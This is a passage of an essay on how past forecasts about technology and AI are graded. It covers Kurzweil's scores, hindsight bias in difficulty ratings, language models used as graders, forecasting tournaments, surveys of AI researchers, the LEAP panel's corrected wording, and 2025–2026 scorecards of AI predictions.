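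None of the three gave probabilities, and Karnofsky chose not to ask Arb to guess how confident they had been. He cared more about whether they could make interesting predictions that often came true. Whether to consider confidence also affects how people judge *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) calls it one of professional futurism's most famous products. A later study judged about 45 per cent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser interpreted the book as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky considered 45 per cent a respectable share for interesting predictions, though he thought they were stated too boldly. Both can be right, but only Muehlhauser's reading helps readers estimate how much to discount other confident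 futurists' forecasts.

### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people graded them, as did a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, offered 105 statements in random order, and 34 people sent back grades.

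| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | About a quarter | About a tenth | About two thirds |

Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94 per cent) in one assessment of his own record and 127 of 147 (86 per cent) in another. He added that even the predictions he counted as wrong "were not all wrong". The blogger Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure, and found that 7 per cent of them had come true.

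These graders reached totals of 108, 147 and 172 because they were not counting the same things. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the sentence scored 50 per cent although its bold claim had failed. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, by counting one failed idea several times. All the graders agreed that five of the statements for 2019 were false, and those five describe different parts of one idea, lifelike virtual reality.

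A grader's generosity matters at least as much as the counting. Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Taken as written, 4.5 came true. Giving credit for being right about the direction of change, as graders often do for futurists, raised the score to between seven and eight.

Armstrong tried to set the grading rules beforehand. His instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but no benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. Graders were to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. The Youtopia group received nearly the same instructions, but without the rule to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. If they marked some statements false because the previous one was false, that may explain part of their harsher verdict.

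Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score. But a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that volunteer graders' mistakes don't cancel out. Most random claims about the future are false, so a grader who misunderstands a prediction will usually mark it wrong. Volunteers may also not have heard of a new product that made a prediction true.

The 2020 graders disagreed most about Kurzweil's prediction that by 2019 computation would be everywhere, so a student's not having a computer would be "rarely an issue". The standard deviation of the grades was 1.7, which means that many graders were sure of their answers but disagreed about whether the prediction was true. An even split between "true" and "false" would have given a standard deviation of 2, and an even spread over the five possible answers would have given 1.4.

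A grader who counts phones as computers will say that nearly every student in a rich country had one in 2019. Another, thinking of children who had to write essays on those phones, will say that the lack of a proper computer was still a problem. Even if both accept the same statistics on laptops, they can disagree about how many children "rarely" allows. The volunteers did their grading in the spring of 2020, just after schools had closed and lessons had moved online. Armstrong asked them to grade 2019 and ignore the present, but a pupil without a laptop must have been easier to picture that April than a year before.

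### How hard was it to foresee?

A high score means little if the predictions were easy, so Arb rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction was rated 1 if people generally knew it already, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on.

A grader has to know what happened to decide whether a prediction came true. But that knowledge makes it harder to judge how difficult the prediction was, which depends on what people believed in 1949 or 1964. Arb's scorers had to guess at those beliefs. Hindsight bias would make the hits look more obvious than they were and the misses more outlandish, so scorers would tend to rate too few hits and too many misses as difficult.

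Heinlein's record looks like that, with 1 of 17 difficult predictions right and 18 of the other 43. But he may have been bad at bold predictions. Clarke and Asimov show a slight opposite pattern. Clarke was right on 58 per cent of his difficult predictions and 45 per cent of the rest, and Asimov on 48 and 42 per cent. It would be odd if harder predictions really came true more often. Perhaps a detail that turns out to match looks more striking than one that doesn't, which would raise the difficulty ratings of correct predictions. With groups this small, chance could also explain the pattern.

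Individual ratings are unreliable too. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. This prediction had a score of at least 4 when Karnofsky drafted his article, but Arb then lowered it to 3. Karnofsky disagreed, finding it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that still had a 4. The lower score is supported by the fact that the first communications satellites were already in orbit in 1964, though a higher one makes sense given that people still had to telephone a place rather than a person.

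Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 includes sketches of invented people, one of whom, Halley Archer, begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002 at the age of 92. Arb counted this as a failed prediction, though Clarke may have meant it as fictional detail. Arb also gave it a difficulty of 1, the score for something already generally known, even though a treatment against death was not generally known.

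Armstrong avoided the problem by telling his graders not to penalise triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a true prediction. This keeps one kind of hindsight out of the grades, but it rewards forecasters who pad their lists with trivial predictions. The prediction for 2019 with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it as less trivial than it looks, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He may be right, but he made this argument in 2020, when the outcome was already known.

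Blind grading could help if one person rated a prediction's difficulty without seeing the outcome or the author's name, and another checked whether it came true. This should work for obscure claims, such as Clarke's 1950 estimate of the exhaust speeds that rocket motors would reach, but it can't work for predictions of phones with screens, because every rater already knows that they exist.

Sources from the period are more useful there. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would see their callers on a phone's screen and also use it to study documents and read books. Karnofsky thought this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. But AT&T was demonstrating a telephone with a screen at the New York World's Fair in 1964, so the prediction of video calls followed an existing trend. Asimov's insight was that people would also use the screen for reading. Other people's forecasts from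 the same year would allow the same kind of check.

A reader's opinion recorded at the time would be better still. One commenter on Armstrong's results had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. If that copy survives, it would show how well one ordinary reader judged the same predictions. Another commenter proposed using as a control a 1998 book of predictions by a "remote viewer", a person who claims to see distant events by psychic means. The book predicted, for instance, that the average computer would have 128 megabytes of memory in 2008. If the same volunteers gave the psychic and Kurzweil similar grades, Kurzweil's theory of technological progress would explain little of his score.

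### Language models as graders

Reading old books and grading hundreds of statements is slow, but language models can now do much of the work. Jonny Spicer tried this in 2025 for Sage, a forecasting organisation, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. He gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions and score them as Arb had. The number of predictions GPT-4o found varied widely between runs, from 6 to 17, while the reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17.

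In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave the same score to 7 of them, half of Arb's list. This may overstate the method's accuracy, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, and he reported no test on a second article. Newer models would probably be more consistent. But matching Arb is a modest goal, since Arb's grades are open to dispute, and Spicer left out difficulty ratings, which he expected to be trickier.

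In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, describes a much larger attempt. He took the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In December 2025 he had GPT-5.1 read all 930 discussions, work out what had happened since and grade the commenters from A+ to F. This took about an hour and cost $58. He chose the discussions by date, so he could not favour people he already thought prescient, and he published the data and code.

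The grades measure something looser than forecasting skill. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters and gives the model's reason for each grade. One commenter earned an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War, which is not a prediction. Another got an A+ partly for saying that a common encryption method would stay safe for decades, although only one decade had passed. In a different discussion, the same commenter lost a little credit for recommending two suppliers of website security certificates that the industry later stopped trusting. That deduction looks like outcome bias, unless there were already good reasons to distrust them in 2015.

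Some of the people graded were puzzled. One of them said in the Hacker News discussion that they thought they'd done "a fairly good job at not making predictions". Another user pointed out that "the sun will rise tomorrow" ought to get top marks under such a system, and a third worried that people would retreat to safe and boring positions. But somebody who had opened a few of the threads found that bold comments usually got the best grades, while some of the worst went to people who said that nothing interesting ever happens.

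### Whether a model can set the outcome aside

Karpathy prompted the model to use "our benefit of hindsight" and to grade people "considering what happened". Even an unbiased grader following that prompt would reward people who turned out to be right, whether or not they had reasoned well. To identify who reasoned well in 2015, the model would have to judge what was reasonable to expect at the time, and neither Karpathy nor Spicer tested whether it can.

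A language model may well struggle with this, because it learns from what people wrote after the event, including their explanations of why a product was bound to succeed. Fischhoff thought that people become biased by fitting an outcome into everything else they know, and training may have a similar effect on a model. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't remove what it has learned.

The suspicion is easy to test with false endings, as in Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment. A researcher could attach true or invented endings to old forum threads about obscure events, and check whether the model rates whichever ending it has just read as more likely. Unlike a student, a model can start each trial with no memory of the last, so the same model could be tested with a true ending, a false one and none. Famous events would not work, since the model already knows how they turned out.

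A more thorough remedy would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date. A model trained only on text from 1964 or earlier could estimate how likely phones with readable screens seemed then, without having learned whether they came to exist. Keeping later text out is difficult, however. A scan of a 1950 book may include an introduction from 1990, and a web page dated 2015 may contain edits made years later. One such leak could make an event look foreseeable when it wasn't.

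Old text is also scarce, especially from before the web, and a model trained on little of it may be a poor forecaster. If it gave phone screens a 2 per cent chance, that could mean that informed people in 1964 had no reason to expect them, or only that the model was trained on too few engineering journals. Researchers could check the model by having it forecast hundreds of other events from after 1964 and computing its Brier score. If it did well, it could supply the simple baseline that Muehlhauser found missing from the old studies. But because much of what engineers knew never reached print, its forecasts would still be better evidence of what a well-read person might have expected than of what the best-informed specialist could have predicted.

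Hindsight can still affect the choice of questions. People ask the 1964 model about phone screens because phones now have them, and may not think to ask about the cars and buses that Asimov expected to travel a foot or two above the ground. A fairer test would ask the model about every prediction in his article, including the ones that proved wrong.

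## Forecasts collected in advance: a 2022 tournament and the expert surveys

The people who graded Asimov and Kurzweil had to supply the deadlines, the rules and the standard of comparison themselves, decades later. Some researchers now settle most of this before anyone makes a forecast. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, participants gave numerical forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics so that others could score the forecasts later.

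### What the tournament's forecasters expected of AI

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody could revise them after seeing it.

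By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had given to each of four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

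| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was almost the same as the 8 per cent that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

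If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But language models improved at many things at once, so the results were closely related. If an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance was 2.3 per cent, or 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. A reader choosing between the two groups should therefore favour the experts on AI by a factor of between 4 and 65, probably much nearer to 4.

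### Equal accuracy overall

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance.

The climate questions help to explain this. For the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these questions, as on the AI ones, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

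Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

They did not beat two very simple rules, though, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Muehlhauser had complained that old forecasting studies almost never included a comparison like this, and here it makes the forecasters look much less impressive. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than extending the trend.

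The questions were easy for the rules in some ways, because many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. These results also combine all 38 questions, so they don't show that extending a line would have predicted the MATH score or the Olympiad medal.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The organisers also hoped to learn whose estimates of long-term risk deserve more weight. If the people who were right about 2024 also tended to give a high (or a low) chance of catastrophe by 2100, that would be some reason to trust their estimates. The organisers divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

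This means that people who think the danger from AI is small can't point to the superforecasters' general record, and people who think it is large can't point to the superforecasters' failure on AI benchmarks as proof that the pessimists were the better forecasters. But the result is weaker evidence that no link exists. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about similar things, measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. The participants were also close together in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

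The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. Like the Metaculus question about a new energy source, this one names a judge in advance because the concept is vague.

### Where progress was slower than forecast

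The 2019 Metaculus forecasts that Prieto graded also underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but they overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

Prieto tests for bias on questions with numerical answers, where each forecast is a spread of probabilities over possible values. Once the true value is known, the grader finds its percentile in that spread. If it falls at the 90th percentile, the forecast gave only a 10 per cent chance to anything higher. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's percentiles should fall evenly between 0 and 100, as they did for the whole set.

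When the forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. But Prieto doubted that some of these questions had much to do with progress in AI. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. So these misses are forecasting errors, but they are poor evidence that AI developed more slowly than people expected.

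The forecasts weren't very informative either, despite the prize money. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the permitted range gets zero. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 30 per cent of them scored below zero. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. The AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

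A more recent set of forecasts came from people who expected AI to move fast. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. Half of all forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

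| | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
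| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than the median forecast, and public concern rose much less than forecasters expected. Their largest underestimate was of revenue. Part of the error came from the question's starting figure, which was several months old. By the end of 2024 the companies' revenue was already running at about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

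The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but it depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025, so the score passed that level about a year earlier than they had forecast. Dating all the forecasts to "late 2024" hides the difference between earlier and later respondents, so a forecast record sometimes needs the day as well as the month.

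The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if somebody had tested them, in which case this forecast was too low as well.

AI Digest also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models in four categories. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 per cent each time, though three questions are very little evidence of forecasting skill. Nobody could grade the forecast for the fourth category, persuasion, because OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025. The question was clear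 enough when AI Digest wrote it, but grading it depended on OpenAI continuing to publish the rating.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year or so than the others. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, but the difference could be chance. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the longer term.

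### The researcher surveys and their two dates

Superforecasters and AI Digest's readers are unusual groups. The best record of ordinary AI researchers' views is a series of surveys that Katja Grace, who found the misread column in the 2012 paper, has led since 2016. Her team invites everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading conferences, pays respondents and says little about the subject in the invitation. In 2023 about 15 per cent of those invited took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The questions have stayed almost identical, which is rare among AI surveys and allows comparisons over time.

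In the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone, such as 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

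This method is reasonable, but there are others. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. Suppose three researchers give a milestone chances of 90, 50 and 25 per cent by 2050. Their average is 55 per cent, so the headline date falls before 2050, whereas taking the median would put it in 2050.

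How the researchers ask the question matters much more. They ask some people when machines will be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when the same will be true of every occupation. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the 2016 dates, and Grace and colleagues give the later ones:

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
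|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are about 70 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than a century apart in the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues don't know why, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a surgeon makes full automation seem further off than reading the words "every task" does. Some people may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although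 the question told them not to.

A second difference in wording also has a large effect, though a smaller one. Half of the respondents received a list of years and filled in probabilities, and the other half received probabilities and filled in years. In 2023, the people who filled in years gave machines an even chance of doing all tasks within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave them an even chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, which were in effect 2040 and 2057.

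People can therefore cite the same survey to show that researchers expect human-level AI soon, by quoting 2040, or that they don't, by quoting 2116. Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot, as people often do in polls. This is plausible for a researcher who works on robot arms and has never needed to think about the automation of all labour.

The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates became much earlier. Even the slower half of the 2023 respondents gave 34 years, less than the 37 years given by the whole 2022 group. The larger pool of conferences doesn't seem to explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to the answers.

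### The same milestones, asked twice

The surveys also ask narrower questions, which can be checked much sooner. In 2016 Grace asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander judged that by 2023 six had happened earlier than the researchers' median date and six were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and ChatGPT could by then. Alexander called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

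Three more milestones in his table arrived between six months and a year late. A strict grader would count these as late too, for a total of nine late and six early. He acknowledged that deciding when AI has first achieved something is hard and subjective, and his tables are inconsistent on two milestones. The list for 2016 shows human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022 and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in 2021, but the list for 2022 shows both as not yet achieved.

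In 2022 Grace asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same 32 milestones. This time Alexander counted nine that happened earlier than expected and none that happened later. Some of the nine had already happened when the survey was taken. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. AI could also already sort images into new categories and write simple Python programs, but the researchers expected both in 2025.

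The researchers may have been confused to see past achievements on a list of future ones. But about three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT reached five other milestones that the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away.

Alexander suggests that the 2016 group may not have had better judgment than the 2022 group. People may name a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a certain difficulty, whatever the date. If a problem sounds about six years away, they will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022, and if AI solves it in 2023, only the first group will look prescient. The surveys partly support this explanation. In the six years between them, the predicted date for the typical milestone became three years later. It would have moved by six years if researchers always named the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind and had learned nothing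 new.

The order of events is harder to get right by luck, because a group that predicts every milestone too late can still put them in the right order. The researchers did badly on this measure, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones. In both surveys they placed beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds among the earliest milestones, but AI had still not done it when Alexander wrote.

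### A date of 2054 and a proof in 2026

The mathematics questions produced the largest error. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated that AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing open problem of this kind, which meant about 2050. They expected AI to manage each of the other 38 tasks sooner.

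Grace's team repeated the survey with 1,580 researchers in December 2024, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports. Todd reports that the median date for such a problem was now about 2054. Probably far fewer than 1,580 people gave a date for it. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 answers. If the 2024 survey worked the same way, about 150 people answered this question, and the change from 2050 to 2054 may be noise.

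On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

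The median date of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late, as the result arrived in less than two years. But a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. Someone who believed in an even chance within 30 years, with the same chance every year, would have given about 4.5 per cent to a solution in the first two. The survey also collected respondents' probabilities for the near future, and it would be fairer to grade those.

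The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The milestone may therefore have passed some months before anyone announced a proof, which would make the forecast's error slightly larger.

Other forecasters were closer, but they had answered different questions:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Forecast date or probability | Does the Riemann proof count? |
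|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, December 2024 | AI can solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | Yes, unless the grader insists that AI work alone |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| Metaculus, question opened in October 2024 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | December 2035 | No |

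The Metaculus date comes from the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where only 17 people had made a forecast. The proof does not meet the question's criteria because it had not appeared in a journal and Claude did not work independently. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

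Even if a grader discounts the proof for this reason, the survey's predicted date would still be wrong, because the survey asked about long-standing open problems in general, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important ones by October 2026. But the Metaculus question could stay open for years even if everyone agrees that AI has transformed mathematics.

### How a panel's report misstated its own question

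The 60 per cent forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute set up this panel in 2025 to question the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly and track how each person's views change.

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, finish years of research in days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer on its own. The average answer for that scenario was 23 per cent of panellists. *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the first results, originally said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030, a probability the panel had not given.

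A share of votes is not a probability. Imagine two panellists. Anna is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23 per cent of her colleagues will call it rapid anyway because people read such descriptions differently. Ben sees a 23 per cent chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel will say "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to say it. The share each of them should expect is

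expected share = Σ (probability of a future) × (share who would say "rapid" in that future)

The expected share is 1 × 23 per cent for Anna and 0.23 × 100 per cent plus 0.77 × 0 for Ben, so both can answer 23. But Anna thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will say "rapid", while Ben thinks the chance is 23 per cent. Nobody can tell from the answer what either of them believes. Ben might also have answered zero if he took the question to be about the most likely share.

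A reader raised the problem in November 2025. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, arguing that judging a forecast by the panel's later opinion is an established method. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the post. The new version says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists "will say" the world best matches the rapid scenario.

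The institute had kept the forecasts on file with their dates and exact questions, but the summary that most people read contained a mistake. Without the correction, a grader in 2031 might have computed a Brier score for a 23 per cent chance that no one had stated. The grader should instead compare the 23 per cent with the share of the panel that votes for "rapid". The original wording of the summary also matters, because articles written in November may still repeat it. It is preserved in a comment under the post, where the reader who objected quoted it.

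### The panel's 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned the panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because the same people had answered before, the institute could see who had changed their minds. It asked them to rate how much AI will matter to society in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters were still the more sceptical group, as they had been in the 2022 tournament, but the gap had narrowed.

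Some of the short-term forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

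For AGI, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. The answer also depends on the panel's later opinion, but asking for a probability directly avoids the mistake of 2025. The median expert said 80 per cent and, assuming that it happens, gave a date of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80 per cent and gave a date of 2047.

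People will probably quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the assumption that AGI will happen at all. With an 80 per cent chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That point is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional date is nearer to 2057.

The announcement also contains two definitions of AGI. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote defines it as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. An AI could meet the first definition years before the second, so a future grader will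 need the questionnaire to know which one the panellists saw.

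## Scorecards of 2025 and 2026 that reach opposite verdicts

By the end of 2026, people who had graded recent AI forecasts disagreed about whether the forecasters had expected too much or too little. In October Todd looked back over 18 months and concluded that almost everybody had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much. Todd thought that readers would have done pretty well if they had assumed that whatever the company heads promised within six months would take six to 18.

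*2025 in AI predictions*, one of a series of yearly reviews on LessWrong, found that most of the twelve predictions it graded about 2025 had overestimated AI. Nine were wholly or mostly wrong for this reason, and one because it underestimated AI. Another was partly right. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the only fully correct prediction, that no AI would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks.

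Public ledgers are even harsher. In August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed one success among five settled forecasts. Boys Who Cried AI, a website with 37 entries going back to 1958, calls itself a catalogue of forecasts "that the calendar has since refuted", though some are still open.

Most of these verdicts are compatible, because the graders chose different people and different kinds of prediction, and graded them at different times.

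### Whose predictions, and about what

Todd relied largely on people who had answered set questions, such as the members of the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. Panels like this include forecasts from people who have no strong view and would never have volunteered a prediction. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early. Both of his forecasts were higher than those of most of the panel.

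The LessWrong review collected remarks that people had chosen to make in public. It calls the new predictions it gathers a "convenience sample" and acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the next year or so are more likely to expect something impressive. For example, one remark predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and few people would publicly predict that it wouldn't.

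The AI Forecast Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, which probably favours bold ones even more. The only prediction it counts as correct comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, but the ledger records this as a flat claim that one would.

The verdicts also depend on what the forecasts were about. Todd's examples of underestimates are mostly benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. He also says that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Two of the ledger's four failures are predictions about jobs, namely that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Both scorecards can be right, because forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI will improve while overestimating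 how quickly it will change society.

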